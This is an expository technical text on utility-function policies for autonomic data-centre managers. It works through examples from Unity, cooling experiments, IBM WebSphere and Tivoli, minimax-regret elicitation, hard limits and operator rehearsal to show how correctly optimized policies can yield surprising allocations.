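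At the peak, however, even three servers could not respond quickly enough to earn the trading site any points. With the values from the early test described above, giving all three servers to the batch job would earn 350 points, the highest total available. Once demand eased, three servers could again earn the trading site nearly 1,000 points, so the arbiter moved all of them back.

The arbiter's choice was optimal for the function it had. But that function scored both a slow site and an unavailable one at about zero, even though customers trying to sell shares would surely notice the difference.

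If the operator added 400 points whenever the site was running at all, the site would stay up at the peak, but with only one server and a rapidly growing queue. Three trading servers would earn 400 points, while one trading server and two batch servers would earn 700, including 300 from the batch job. To keep all three servers on the site, the operator has to value something that three overloaded servers do better than one, such as completing requests. If each server completed 60 requests a second, and each of those was worth 4 points, every trading server would add 240 points. A server would add at most 200 points by working on the batch job, so the site would keep all three.

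Walsh and colleagues also changed the function during the run, moving the sharp drop from 30 milliseconds to 40. After the site's manager recalculated, it could earn high utility with fewer servers, and three were enough to earn points at the next peak in demand. A correction can therefore take effect very quickly, provided the operator has worked out which part of the function to correct.

### When the best choice jumps

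Demand on the trading site changed gradually, but the best allocation changed all at once. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the server example, where 120 requests arrive each second and the manager maximizes 100 − (response time in milliseconds) − 10n. If the operator raises the price of a server from 10 points to 12, the utilities become:

| Servers | Response time (ms) | Utility at 10 points a server | Utility at 12 points a server |
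|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | −30 | −36 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 6.7 | −5.3 |

The manager goes from five servers to four, and customers wait 30 percent longer. Yet doubling the price from 5.5 points to 11 would have had no effect, because five servers are best at every price between 5.1 and 11.5. An operator who tested the policy with a few small changes might conclude that the price hardly matters.

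The effect also depends on demand. At 12 points a server, the manager adds the fifth server at 121 requests a second instead of 115, so the operator would see no change at 110 or 130.

At the point where the best choice changes, the two options have the same utility. This is easy to accept for the servers, where the fifth one saves about 11.5 milliseconds, offsetting the roughly 11.5 points deducted for using it. In the Unity run, the switch comes when the trading site with all three servers is worth 350 points, the same as the batch job with all three. An operator who strongly objects to that switch does not regard the two outcomes as equally good, so the function does not match what they want, and the switch helps show where the mistake is.

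### A limit that switches off an air conditioner

*Utility-function-driven energy-efficient cooling in data centers* (2010) reports experiments in a real data centre with two air-conditioning units, both with variable-speed fans. The fan-speed rules described earlier come from Kephart's slides on this kind of cooling. With a single temperature reading, the utility function in the slides amounts to

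U = (money saved on energy) × 1 / (1 + e^(α(T − T_max)))

T is the room's temperature, T_max is the operator's limit and α controls how steeply the second factor falls near the limit. That factor is close to 1 well below the limit, one half at the limit and close to 0 well above it.

Kephart estimates in his notes that running both fans at 60 percent saves about $8,300 a year compared with running both at full speed. Switching one unit off and running the other at 60 percent saves about $9,800, or 18 percent more, but leaves parts of the room warmer. The manager should therefore switch a unit off once the limit is high enough that the extra warmth reduces the temperature factor by less than about 15 percent.

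On the slide, one unit turns off when the limit passes 76°F, but according to the notes, both should keep running at 60 percent until it passes 85°F. The two versions therefore give different settings at 80.6°F, the maximum recommended in 2008 by an American society of heating and cooling engineers. The α values are 0.01 and 0.1 on the slide but 0.5 and 2.5 in the notes, so the two may describe different calculations.

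A simple example shows how much α can matter. Suppose the hottest reading is 78°F with both fans at 60 percent and 82°F with one unit off. Using the savings from the notes, the manager would switch a unit off in these cases:

| α | One unit goes off when the limit is |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 82.9°F |
| 0.5 | above 85.1°F |
| 0.01 | anything at all |

With α at 2, raising the limit from 82.8°F to 82.9°F switches off half the air conditioners and makes the hottest spot four degrees hotter. With α at 0.01, the temperature factor can't differ by more than 4 percent between the two settings, so the manager always chooses the setting that saves more energy. Even if an operator entered a limit of 70°F, the manager would still let the room reach 82°F.

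### The model behind the choice

The operator writes the utility function but usually not the system model, and changing the model can alter the manager's choice as much as changing the utility function. For example, fitting the "snorkels" mentioned earlier changed the best fan speeds, although the utility function stayed the same.

In the example above, with a limit of 80.6°F and α at 2, running both units scores about 8,200. Switching one off scores about 560, because it gives a reading of 82°F, which is over the limit. If new ducts lowered that reading to 79°F, switching one off would score about 9,400, and the manager would do so even though the policy had not changed.

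In this case the change is welcome, because the ducts have made the room easier to cool. But if nobody had fitted ducts and a faulty sensor had started to read three degrees low, the manager would have switched off the same unit and left the racks at 82°F. The operator can't tell these cases apart by studying the policy, and has to compare the manager's predictions with independent measurements.

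Walsh and colleagues built the model for the Unity run in advance. They measured the trading site's response time for 15 minutes at each of several levels of demand, with one, two and three servers, and interpolated linearly between the measurements. During the run, the response time rose sharply twice with no increase in demand, because Java was clearing unused memory. These disturbances were too short to make the arbiter move any servers. An operator watching only the response time would have seen Unity respond to some slow periods and not others.

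### Unintended features of the formula

Some unexpected behavior comes from the mathematical form of the utility function. Kephart's product of step functions scores zero whether one sensor overheats or all ten do. If one sensor is unavoidably too hot, the manager therefore can't raise the score by keeping the other nine cool.

Smoothing the steps removes that defect but leaves another, which appears in a larger room. In *A Unified Approach to Coordinated Energy-Management in Data Centers*, Das, Yarlanki and colleagues studied a commercial data centre with ten air-conditioning units and 186 racks. They multiplied the value of the saved energy by a smooth temperature factor, which had a limit of 80.6°F and used the hottest air returning to any of the units. They then used an airflow model to compare combinations with up to four units off, of which there are 386.

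The combination with the highest score had nine units running and saved 10.3 kilowatts. Its hottest return air was 88.9°F, more than eight degrees over the limit. Das and colleagues noted that the temperature made its utility very small. By their formula, the temperature factor was about 1/4,000.

The formula makes this kind of result hard to avoid. It measures savings against a baseline with no energy-saving measures, here all ten units running. That setting saves nothing, so it scores zero regardless of temperature. Any setting that saves energy scores slightly more, however hot the room gets, so the optimizer could never have recommended leaving all ten units on. Many operators would have wanted that option when every alternative was over the limit.

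Kephart's slides include another form of the utility function, which adds the value of the energy saved to a temperature term that counts the cost of wearing out equipment sooner. Under that form, leaving everything on can have the highest utility, because the cost of heat can exceed the savings on electricity.

An experiment with web servers produced an even stranger recommendation. Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, managed three servers that solved systems of equations for simulated clients. The utility function was

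U = 1000 / (1 + e^((T − 1000)/100)) − 1.2P

where T is the average response time in milliseconds and P is the power in watts. The first part is 500 points at the target of 1,000 milliseconds, 881 at 800 and only 119 at 1,200. In the published paper, the formula for this part has a reversed sign, so slower responses would score higher. The results make sense only with the intended version, but the slip is easy to miss in the formula, and a manager that used it would have had every reason to keep customers waiting.

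The researchers measured response time and power with one, two and three servers, fitted curves to the data and worked out the best choice for each number of clients:

| Clients | Servers to run |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 17 | 1 |
| 17 to 33 | 2 |
| 34 to 56 | 3 |
| More than 57 | 1 |

The last row has the same cause as the empty trading site in Unity. With 55 clients, three servers respond in about 1,000 milliseconds. As more clients arrive, the response score soon approaches zero and can't fall below it, while every watt still subtracts 1.2 points. If each extra server draws 200 watts, running three servers instead of one subtracts 480 points. Once the response time passes about 1,008 milliseconds, the extra servers subtract more points than they add.

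Each client paused for about a second between requests, so 55 clients with a one-second response time produce about 27 requests a second, or 9 for each server. If one server had to handle 58 clients at 9 requests a second, they would wait more than five seconds for each answer. The prototype always kept at least one server on. Without that restriction, the formula would have given its highest value with all three switched off.

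This never happened in the experiment, because demand peaked at about 55 clients and the last row was an extrapolation. The researchers replayed four days of visits to a NASA website at ten times the original speed. The system met its target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals, and they estimated that it would use 25.7 percent less energy over a week. They had to simulate switching servers off, because a real server takes five to ten minutes to start, which was too slow for the replay. The good results don't show what the same policy would do on an unusually busy day.

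### Managers that work against each other

Large data centres often use separate products to manage performance, power and availability. Their objectives can conflict over a single machine. An availability manager may be set to keep a spare server idle in case another fails, while a power manager is set to switch it off and a performance manager is set to put it to work. Kephart warned that unexpected behaviour can emerge when managers do not communicate effectively.

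In the server example, suppose the performance manager still maximizes 100 − T − 10n and has chosen five servers. The operator then adds a power manager that slows the processors until they are 80 percent busy, so as not to waste electricity on unused speed. The performance manager measures the new speed and chooses again, and the two take turns:

| Latest change | Servers | Requests each can complete per second | Response time (ms) |
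|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 50 | 38 |
| Processors slow down | 5 | 30 | 167 |
| Servers added | 8 | 30 | 67 |
| Processors slow down | 8 | 18.75 | 267 |
| Servers added | 12 | 18.75 | 114 |
| Processors slow down | 12 | 12.5 | 400 |
| Servers added | 18 | 12.5 | 171 |

The service now has more than three times as many servers and takes more than four times as long to respond. Each added server leaves the others less busy, so the power manager slows them all down. This will continue until the processors reach their minimum speed or the pool runs out of servers. Both policies look sensible, and an operator could study either one for a long time without finding the problem.

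Das and colleagues avoided this kind of conflict in their 2008 experiment by giving the performance and power managers a coordinator with one utility function that covered both response time and power. When the coordinator chose to turn off a server, the performance manager first sent new requests elsewhere, and then the power manager shut the server down. If orders to switch servers on and off came too close together, the power manager could ignore them or cancel an operation already under way. Das and colleagues chose this arrangement over a single central manager because companies already owned separate products and were unlikely to replace them all.

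A joint function removes the conflict between the objectives, but the protection against rapid switching makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. An operator who calculated the best number of servers might still find a different number running because the power manager had not carried out the last command.

### Tabulating the manager's choices

Operators can often easily predict the general effect of a utility policy. In Kephart's experiment with three utility functions, an operator could have guessed that a function favouring maximum performance would save less power than one that only required the system to meet its SLAs. Nobody could have calculated the maximum saving of 65 percent from the function alone, because it depends on how much spare capacity the servers have.

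Even the remaining function, which exchanges 10 percent of performance for 10 percent of power, can be misunderstood. An operator might think performance would never fall by more than 10 percent. But if the function only sets a rate of exchange, the manager could also accept a 40 percent loss of performance for a 45 percent saving in power.

Rules have the opposite weakness, because they hide the trade-off. An operator who sees only the instruction to run one web server for more than 57 clients can't tell whether it is a typing mistake, a precaution against overloading the power supply or a deliberate decision to give up on the clients. The utility function lets the operator trace the instruction to a response score that stops at zero and decide whether that was intended. The published list also has no rule for exactly 57 clients, a gap that can't occur when a manager calculates the best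 choice for each situation.

An operator can have both kinds of information by keeping the utility function and tabulating the choices it leads to. Das and colleagues computed such a table before their experiment began, and the coordinator used it to look up its choices. Anyone reading the table would have noticed the problem in the last row within seconds, but finding it in the formula takes some algebra. A column for predicted response time would have made the problem more obvious, because the time would have jumped from about one second to more than five.

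Charts can do the same for a system that is already running. For the Unity run, Walsh and colleagues plotted how much one, two or three servers were worth to the trading site, next to the actual allocation. During the peak, no number of servers was worth anything to the site, so the arbiter took them all away. An operator who saw only the allocation could easily have suspected a fault in the arbiter.

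A system may not follow a table of optimal choices exactly. In another experiment in Kephart's slides, managers controlled nine servers under a similar trace of web traffic and cut power use by an average of 27 percent without breaking the SLA. They used a precomputed table, but looked up forecast demand instead of current demand. They also ran slightly more capacity than the table required, because servers take minutes to start, and followed extra rules to avoid switching too often. An accurate preview has to include these adjustments.

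Before relying on any response time in the row for more than 57 clients, the operator would also need to know that the row came from curves that extended beyond the data.

None of these experiments tested how well operators could predict what a system would do under rules, goals and utility functions. The worked cases show that utility functions can produce surprising behavior, but not how often experienced operators would be surprised, or whether they would predict the behavior better from a long list of rules.

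Tables also become unwieldy as systems grow. Das and colleagues could measure every option because they had only three server counts and one changing quantity, the number of clients. They expected this approach to fail on a larger system. With six changing quantities and ten levels of each, a full table would have a million rows. An operator could instead check only the situations that matter most, such as the busiest hour of the year or the failure of a cooling unit, or test the policy on simulated demand. Some abrupt changes in settings will fall between the situations they choose, so it makes sense to check more cases between any two neighbouring ones that lead to very different settings.

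## Where the numbers in a utility function come from

The researchers who built Unity chose its utility functions themselves. An operator with real customers needs numbers that reflect what each service is worth, and even advocates of utility functions expected those numbers to be hard to obtain. Walsh and colleagues concluded in 2004 that people would often struggle to express how much they value the parts of a large, complex system. Kephart, who considered this the main obstacle to using utility functions, suggested in 2005 that researchers might adapt preference-elicitation methods from electronic commerce. In his 2011 slides, he still listed elicitation first among the technologies the field needed.

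Those slides list three ways to get a utility function: take it from a service-level agreement, fill in a simple template, or ask people about their preferences.

### Copying a contract

Suppose a hosting company receives $100 for every hour in which a customer's average response time is 200 milliseconds or less. It receives nothing if the average is between 200 and 500 milliseconds, and pays a $50 penalty if it is above 500. The operator can copy these amounts into a utility function without asking anyone what fast service is worth.

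However, the manager will then treat 201 and 499 milliseconds as equally good, and 501 milliseconds as no better than a minute. The two companies chose these thresholds to settle what one owes the other, and the customer's actual losses are unlikely to jump at the same points.

A utility function copied from a contract can also place no value on preventing further downtime once a penalty is due. For example, an agreement that promises 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the penalty is a fixed sum, the company owes it after 44 minutes, and further downtime that month doesn't increase it. Walsh and colleagues suggested adding the value of the data centre's reputation to the function, but somebody then has to estimate that value in dollars.

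A contract also doesn't necessarily specify how to trade one promise against another. One of Kephart's examples involves both response time and the amount of recent data that a failure may destroy. An agreement might set a separate target for each, but when the system is too busy to meet both, the manager needs a measure of how much extra response time is acceptable to avoid losing another hour of data.

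### Filling in a template

A template fixes the form of the function and leaves the operator a few numbers to supply. To balance performance against power, Kephart often used

U = (performance score) − εP

where P is the power in watts and ε is the value of saving one watt. In his experiment with nine servers, the performance score was 1 when the system met its SLA and 0 when it did not, so ε was the only number left to choose.

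Choosing ε can be easy. Suppose each server draws 200 watts, so that running all nine takes 1,600 watts more than running one. If ε is less than 1/1,600, or 0.000625, the extra power always subtracts less than the one point for meeting the SLA. The manager will then meet the SLA whenever it can, using as few servers as possible, and any smaller positive value of ε leads to the same decisions.

With ε at 0.001, each server subtracts 0.2 points. If meeting the SLA takes seven servers, the six extra servers subtract 1.2 points, so the manager runs one server and breaks the agreement. An operator who always puts the SLA first only needs to make ε small enough to avoid this, but one who would sometimes miss the target to save power has to decide how large a saving would justify a miss, and the template doesn't help with that decision.

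Kephart's group found it harder to write a utility function for cooling and tried several templates. One multiplies energy savings by a temperature factor. Its minimum and maximum temperatures can come from an engineering society's recommendations, but those recommendations don't give a value for α, which sets how steep the curve is near each limit and can determine whether an air conditioner stays on.

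The additive version looks more promising because each of its numbers has a source. Multiplying the energy saved by the price of electricity, about 8.3 cents a kilowatt-hour in Kephart's calculations, gives the savings in dollars. The operator finds the yearly cost of wear by dividing each device's purchase price by its expected lifetime at a given temperature.

But Kephart found that published lifetimes differed widely. According to one figure, a 35°C rise in temperature cut the lifetime of Seagate disk drives to a quarter, while Google reported little deterioration below 40°C.

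If the Seagate figure means the same percentage loss for every degree, each degree Celsius shortens a drive's life by about 4 percent. If a room contains $1 million of such equipment, which normally lasts five years, replacing it costs $200,000 a year. One extra degree would add about $8,000 a year, almost as much as the $8,300 that Kephart's data centre could save by running both fans at 60 percent. According to Google, the same degree would cost almost nothing as long as the drives stayed below 40°C, so two careful operators could fill in this template with different figures and get opposite recommendations.

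### Deciding with incomplete numbers

Asking people or programs for values takes time, but a manager may not need a complete utility function to make a good decision. Suppose a data centre has one spare server, worth between 20 and 60 points to application A and between 30 and 40 to application B.

The regret of a choice is how far it falls short of the best choice, given the true values. The manager doesn't know the true values, but it can work out the worst case:

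| Server goes to | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | Worth 20 to A and 40 to B | 20 |
| B | Worth 30 to B and 60 to A | 30 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the manager makes the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, so it gives the server to A. If it compared only the lowest possible values, it would give the server to B, because B's is 30 and A's is 20.

Now suppose the manager queries the server's value to A, and the answer is exactly 25 points. Giving the server to A could now fall up to 15 points short of the best choice. After this one answer, the manager switches its choice to B, which carries no risk of regret because B gains at least 30 points.

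Asking about B would have been much less useful, because A would have remained at least as good a choice under the rule whatever B's exact value was. The manager should therefore ask about A first, and it may not need an exact number. It can ask whether the server is worth at least 40 points to A. If the answer is yes, A should get the server. If the answer is no, the worst regret of choosing B falls to 10 points, compared with 20 for choosing A, so B gets the server.

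### Dividing a pool with fewer questions

Boutilier and colleagues applied this rule to a whole pool of servers. In their model, an arbiter queries each application's workload manager for the value of a particular share of the pool. Calculating the value of even one share may require both optimization and simulation, so the arbiter is designed to make as few queries as possible.

Each answer also narrows the possible values of nearby shares, because Boutilier and colleagues assumed that extra servers never lower an application's utility. If four servers are worth 20 points and eight are worth 100, six must be worth between 20 and 100. Once an answer sets the value of six at 90, seven must be worth between 90 and 100.

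Let a be a possible division of the servers, u a set of utility functions that fits the answers so far, and V(a, u) the total value of that division. The maximum regret of a is

MR(a) = max [V(a′, u) − V(a, u)]

where the maximum covers every alternative division a′ and every such u. The arbiter looks for the division with the smallest MR.

The arbiter first requests each manager's value for no servers, the whole pool and two random shares. It then finds the best division under the rule, and the rival division that could beat it by the most. If the possible loss is acceptable, the arbiter stops. Otherwise, it requests one more value from each manager and calculates again. This value is for the middle of an uncertain range that contains the manager's share under either the current division or its rival.

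Boutilier and colleagues ran simulations with three and four workload managers, each with two classes of customer. The contracts paid well for response times below a threshold and nothing above it, with a slightly smoothed step between the two. In sample runs, the maximum regret fell roughly exponentially as the arbiter made more queries, but much more slowly when the arbiter chose shares at random or repeatedly halved every range. The regret fell more slowly with four managers than with three because there were more unknown values.

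These results are encouraging, but they come from a simple queueing model, and Boutilier and colleagues proved that the method can't always do so well. Suppose an application is worth nothing until it receives a certain share of the pool, at which point it reaches its full value. The arbiter may never find that exact share, and in the worst case no finite number of questions can bring the maximum regret below half the full value of the most valuable application. Repeated halving is guaranteed to reach that level within 12 questions per manager for three managers, or 24 for four.

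The worst case arises only if the pool can be divided without limit. With 20 indivisible servers, each application has only 21 possible shares, so the arbiter could eventually query all of them.

The calculations were a more immediate problem. The researchers cut processor time by a factor of nearly 100 by quickly ruling out divisions that could not be best, but they still found it impractical to go beyond 15 questions per manager with more than four managers. They tentatively estimated that, with four managers, each additional question per manager would make the calculation take about four times as long.

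*New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing* (Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues, 2005) introduced a significantly faster algorithm. Its new methods of choosing questions found near-optimal divisions from very little utility information. The paper also compared these methods with Nelder–Mead, a standard search technique that needs less computation because it compares sampled values without calculating regret.

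### The questions went to software

In both papers, the arbiter queried other programs. The workload managers in the 2003 simulation already had contracts that specified a payment for every response time. Querying them saved the arbiter from collecting complete curves, but nobody had to work out what a faster response was worth.

Kephart uses the word "elicit" for both tasks in his slides. He begins each worked example by eliciting a utility function for the service, and he also cites work by Patrascu and colleagues as a way for the arbiter to avoid requesting a full curve. Progress on the arbiter's task does not necessarily make the operator's task easier.

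A workload manager can return the same value for seven servers, such as 93.6 points, every time the arbiter queries it, but an operator might say 90 today and 110 tomorrow, or guess quickly to finish the questions. If the arbiter treats a wrong answer as exact, it may rule out the operator's true preferences, and the regret it calculates will no longer be a reliable limit on the loss.

People may also not know their preferences until they face a particular case. Kephart's example from the early field studies is a policy of updating the operating system every four months. Its gaps become clear only when an update might be incompatible with other software or is due when the system is too busy to stop. Kephart wanted languages that could express preferences about cost, performance, security and risk but were structured enough to minimize mistakes.

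Minimax regret could still be useful with people. It would show an operator when further questions were no longer worth the effort, and a question such as "Is this worth at least 40 points?" is easier to answer than one that asks for an exact value. But Boutilier and colleagues did not test this on operators, so their experiments don't show how many questions people would tolerate or how accurately they would answer.

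### What operators entered in WebSphere

Operators of IBM's commercial products entered goals and ratings, which the software converted into the quantities it used. One such product, WebSphere Extended Deployment, managed application performance, and IBM later built similar features into WebSphere Application Server under the name Intelligent Management.

According to IBM's *Administering Intelligent Management* (2012), an operator can give a service policy an average response-time goal, a percentile goal such as 90 percent of requests within one second, or a "discretionary" goal. For either of the first two, the operator also selects an importance level from lowest to highest. Discretionary is the default and indicates work without significant value, so work is treated as low-value unless the operator chooses another goal.

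Importance levels can express some preferences simply. For internet telephone calls, IBM recommends two policies, both with a goal of 75 milliseconds. One gives low importance to requests to start a new call, and the other gives high importance to all other call traffic. When capacity is short, the system should therefore favour calls already in progress, and the operator doesn't have to decide what a call is worth.

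Setting the response-time goal takes more knowledge of the application. Suppose a request takes 200 milliseconds on an idle server. If the operator sets a goal of 150 milliseconds, the software calculates that additional servers cannot achieve it and never starts any, however long customers wait. Mainframe operators could protect favoured work by giving it an unattainable goal, but here such a goal would deprive the work of extra servers.

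IBM suggests starting points for percentile goals, based on how long a request takes on an idle server. These are some of them:

| Response-time goal | Tight goal | Loose goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the idle time | 75% of requests | 50% of requests |
| 4 times | 94% | 76% |
| 6 times | 99% | 88% |
| 8 times | 99% | 94% |

The percentages in the tight goals closely match what the online shop's queueing model predicts when servers are about 31 percent busy, and those in the loose goals match its predictions for about 65 percent. According to the model, raising a goal from 76 to 94 percent of requests within 800 milliseconds would take more than twice as many servers for the same demand. The service policy has no entry for the price of a server, so an operator could make this change without realising how much hardware it would take.

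### Turning importance into a number

To compare the utilities of applications of different importance, a manager needs a numerical weight for each level. A simple function, which is zero at the goal like Extended Deployment's, shows how much can depend on the weights:

U = w(G − T)/G

G is the operator's response-time goal, T is the actual response time and w is the weight for the importance level. This formula is an illustration, not IBM's own.

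Suppose customer orders have high importance and a response-time goal of 500 milliseconds, while reports have low importance and a goal of 2 seconds. The manager has one spare server, which it could use to reduce the response time for orders from 600 milliseconds to 550, or for reports from 3 seconds to 2.2. As a fraction of the goal, the improvement is 0.1 for orders and 0.4 for reports.

If high importance counts three times as much as low, the server is worth 0.3 to orders and 0.4 to reports, so reports get it. If high importance counts five times as much, the server is worth 0.5 to orders, so orders get it. The operator enters the same goals and importance levels in both cases.

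An operator who disagreed with the first result could tighten the goal for orders to 250 milliseconds. The improvement would then be 0.2 of the goal, or 0.6 after weighting, and orders would get the server, but the policy would contain a goal that the business doesn't have.

The false goal would also affect the alerts. In Intelligent Management, operators can request a notification when the system misses a goal by a set margin for a set time. With a goal of 90 percent, a margin of 5 percent and a period of five seconds, they are notified only when fewer than 85 percent of requests are on time for five seconds in a row. An operator who tightened a goal to gain a server could therefore receive alerts about service that the business considers good.

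IBM warns that rating all work as highest can create a bottleneck. In the simple function, these ratings would multiply every application's utility by the same weight, so the manager would make the same choices as if all work had the lowest rating.

### How the orchestrator estimated the risk of missing a goal

Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which moved servers between applications, needed different information. *Automated Provisioning using Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator and Enterprise Workload Manager* (Winkelbauer and Buzzetti, 2007) describes how it worked with another IBM performance manager. The operator gave each application a silver, gold or platinum priority and could set a minimum and maximum number of servers for each group.

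A component called an objective analyzer takes measurements from the performance manager and estimates the probability of missing a goal with different numbers of servers over different periods. The orchestrator uses these estimates to decide where to put servers. If none are free, it may take some from a lower-priority group and give them to a higher-priority one.

Like the softened goals described earlier, the probability of a miss does not reflect how large the miss would be. Suppose two applications have the same priority and another server would reduce that probability equally for either one. The orchestrator then has no basis for favouring an application that would miss its goal by ten seconds over one that would miss by ten milliseconds.

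The performance manager also had its own importance levels for different classes of work. An operator could give an application's requests the highest importance there and still rate the application silver in the orchestrator. To get consistent behaviour from the two products, the operator would have to keep their ratings matched.

### Connecting the two products

Kephart's slides describe how IBM's researchers connected Extended Deployment to the orchestrator in three stages. In the first, Extended Deployment reported how much processor speed it needed, for example 300 million cycles a second. If the orchestrator could supply only 250 million, it could not determine whether the shortage would be a minor inconvenience or a disaster.

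In the second stage, Extended Deployment reported the utility of different numbers of servers. The researchers filled in the values between these points and used the converter described earlier to turn the utilities into probabilities of a breach. This gave the orchestrator more accurate information about the applications' needs without changing how it made decisions. In the third stage, the researchers modified the orchestrator to use the utilities directly.

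The third arrangement also allowed other products to request servers, as long as they could estimate the servers' value to them. Kephart made the change gradually because the release schedules were mismatched and because a sudden change to established products could alienate their existing customers.

Das and colleagues concluded from an experiment that utility-based allocation was commercially viable and responded flexibly to changes in workload and objectives. Kephart and Das describe the setting as a prototype data centre. The experiment is therefore evidence that the two products could work together, but it did not test whether customers' operators could choose goals that produced the results they wanted.

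### Control over the inputs

Operators of these products controlled the inputs to a utility function. They could change a goal, an importance level or a limit on the number of servers. IBM's designers controlled the shape of the curve and the weight of each importance level, and the service policy had no setting for either.

This was probably a sensible compromise for most customers. A response-time goal has a clear meaning, and ranking applications is much easier than assigning a value to every millisecond of response time. The designers could also choose a curve that suited the optimization software, as the developers of Faro later did.

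The compromise undermines one of the main arguments for utility functions, that they state trade-offs openly. An operator who sees "high" and "low" on the screen can't tell whether the system will delay reports by one second or ten to make orders slightly faster. If the result is wrong, the operator can change an input, but may have to enter a misleading goal to get the right behaviour.

A product could keep the simple form and ask the operator about the trade-offs that follow from it. In the example with one spare server, it could ask, "Should we make orders 50 milliseconds faster, even if reports take 0.8 seconds longer than they otherwise would?" With the function above, a "yes" means that high importance should count at least four times as much as low, so the operator would have set a limit on the weight without having to choose a number.

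## Limits, rehearsal and human-written strategies

Operators who can't set a manager's weights, or don't trust them, can still control it by forbidding some settings, trying out a policy before relying on it, or letting the manager choose only among procedures that people have written.

### Hard limits

A hard limit rules out some settings before the manager compares the rest. *General-Purpose Autonomic Computing Framework User Guide* (Calinescu, 2009) describes a manager called GPAC, whose utility policies list the conditions that new settings must satisfy separately from the function to maximize. Each policy also lists the resources to manage, the settings the manager may change and the system model to use. In Calinescu's example, several services share one server, and their shares of the processor must total no more than 100 percent. That limit is physical, but an operator could add others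 by choice, such as a minimum share for a low-priority service.

The earlier server example shows how a limit changes the best choice. Each server completes 50 requests a second, and the manager maximizes 100 − (response time in milliseconds) − 10n. Suppose the operator now allows at most four servers, to keep the bill down:

| Requests per second | Best number without the limit | Response without the limit (ms) | Response with the limit (ms) | Utility lost |
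|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 120 | 5 | 38 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 160 | 6 | 43 | 100 | 37 |
| 180 | 6 | 50 | 200 | 130 |

An operator who tested the limit at a load of 120 requests a second would think it had almost no effect. At 180, the limit makes customers wait four times as long, and at 200 the four servers can't keep up.

A limit can never raise the manager's own score, because the manager could already choose any setting the limit permits. Operators need limits because the utility function or the model may be wrong. In the experiment with three web servers, for example, a single server scored highest once there were more than 57 clients. Requiring at least three servers when there were many clients would have lowered the score, but it would have cut the wait for 58 clients from more than five seconds to a little over one.

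A manager can always keep its own settings within a limit, but its ability to keep results within a limit depends on demand and on the accuracy of its model. *Collective Autoscaling for Cloud Microservices* (2021) presents an autoscaler, COLA, that minimizes cost while trying to keep response time under a target. COLA missed the target on 10 of 63 workloads. On the 53 where it met the target, it cost an average of 19.3 percent less than the next cheapest autoscaler.

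People also tend to set limits too cautiously. Every job on Google's internal cloud has a limit on the processor time and memory it may use, and the system can stop a task that exceeds its memory limit. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that people therefore requested more than their jobs needed, and that charging them for what they reserved had only a limited effect. Jobs with manual limits had 46 percent slack, or unused reserved capacity, compared with 23 percent for jobs managed by Autopilot, Google's autoscaler. If slack is a share of the limit, a job that uses 54 gigabytes of memory would reserve 100 gigabytes at the manual rate and about 70 at Autopilot's.

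Although the manual limits were generous, Autopilot cut the number of jobs that suffered severely from running out of memory by a factor of ten. Users can still set upper and lower bounds on the limits it chooses, so they can rule out extreme values without having to find the right one.

### What administrators did before a change

*Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) described how administrators prepare for risky changes. Pairs of researchers followed database and website administrators in large American service centres for three to five days at a time. They collected nearly 200 hours of video in total.

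The administrators rehearsed a great deal. They could spend a week preparing a handful of commands, which they then ran on the live system during a scheduled maintenance period. At one site, they first tried a change on three kinds of practice system. "Sandbox" machines held no data, so people could try anything on them. Test machines held sample data and applications, and staging machines were exact copies of the live ones. Rehearsal also let the administrators time each step and practise solving problems.

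Rehearsals could go wrong too. An administrator whom the researchers call Christine had to move some database tables to a new file system, a job she had never done. A colleague, Mike, had notes and scripts from the last time. While editing a script to change the server names, they accidentally deleted a semicolon. They stopped the script when it produced errors, but several commands had already run. They believed it had created a faulty table and spent a long time consulting the manual and trying different commands to delete the table, which did not exist. It took over an hour to return the system to its starting point so that they could run the corrected script.

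Other mistakes came from divided attention. One administrator started the wrong type of backup while discussing a related subject. Another group joked about an award for whoever had most recently typed a command into the wrong window.

Barrett and colleagues argued that autonomic systems would make rehearsal more important. With conventional systems, they wrote, human error is limited to things like mistyped commands, omitted steps and misread responses. High-level policies add the possibility of "misunderstanding between human and computer", in which the manager interprets a valid policy differently from how the operator meant it. They also expected even a perfectly executed change to have more unintended consequences, because one policy would affect many components at once.

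Those claims are predictions. The administrators on the video typed commands and ran scripts on conventional systems, so the study observed no misunderstanding of a high-level policy. The predictions are still reasonable. The Unity arbiter that took every server from the busy trading site followed its utility function exactly, and no spelling check would have caught the problem. Christine and Mike's hour also shows how long two people can hold a false belief about a system that does nothing on its own. A manager that kept changing settings while they investigated would have made the search harder.

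### Trying out a policy

Barrett and colleagues wanted it to be easy to build test systems and to confirm that they still match the live system. They expected operators to need several test systems, each imitating a different part of the live one, since no simulation is perfect. Operators should also be able to write their own tests, because a component's designers can't foresee every way people will use it.

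The size of a test system can affect the result. The pair of scaling rules that endlessly added and removed a server did so with three or four servers, but would not have with nine or more. An operator who tried them on a three-server copy of a twelve-server pool would reject rules that work in the live system. A test on a large pool could also miss a loop that appears at night, when the pool shrinks.

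The demand used in the test matters as much, as the four-server limit shows. Replaying a record of the busiest day is better, although it can't show what would happen on a busier day.

An operator may also want to know how the manager behaves when its measurements are wrong. *Testing the robustness of controllers for self-adaptive systems* proposes testing this by feeding a controller altered readings through the probes that normally report on the system. The method aims to find faults in the controller's design, and it accounts for the possibility that a controller's response depends on earlier events. In a data centre, such a test might make one temperature sensor read three degrees low and check whether the manager switches off an air conditioner that the room needs.

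Software can first check a new policy against the existing ones. Suppose an operator has limited the pool to six servers and a colleague adds a goal of responding within 80 milliseconds. These policies can conflict under heavy load, but a tool that compares only their wording will miss this, because one is about servers and the other about response time. A tool can find the conflict by using the queueing formula. To respond within 80 milliseconds, a server can receive at most 37.5 requests a second, so six servers can meet the goal only up to 225. If the busiest hour brings 240 requests a second, the manager needs a seventh server to meet the goal, so it has to break one of the policies.

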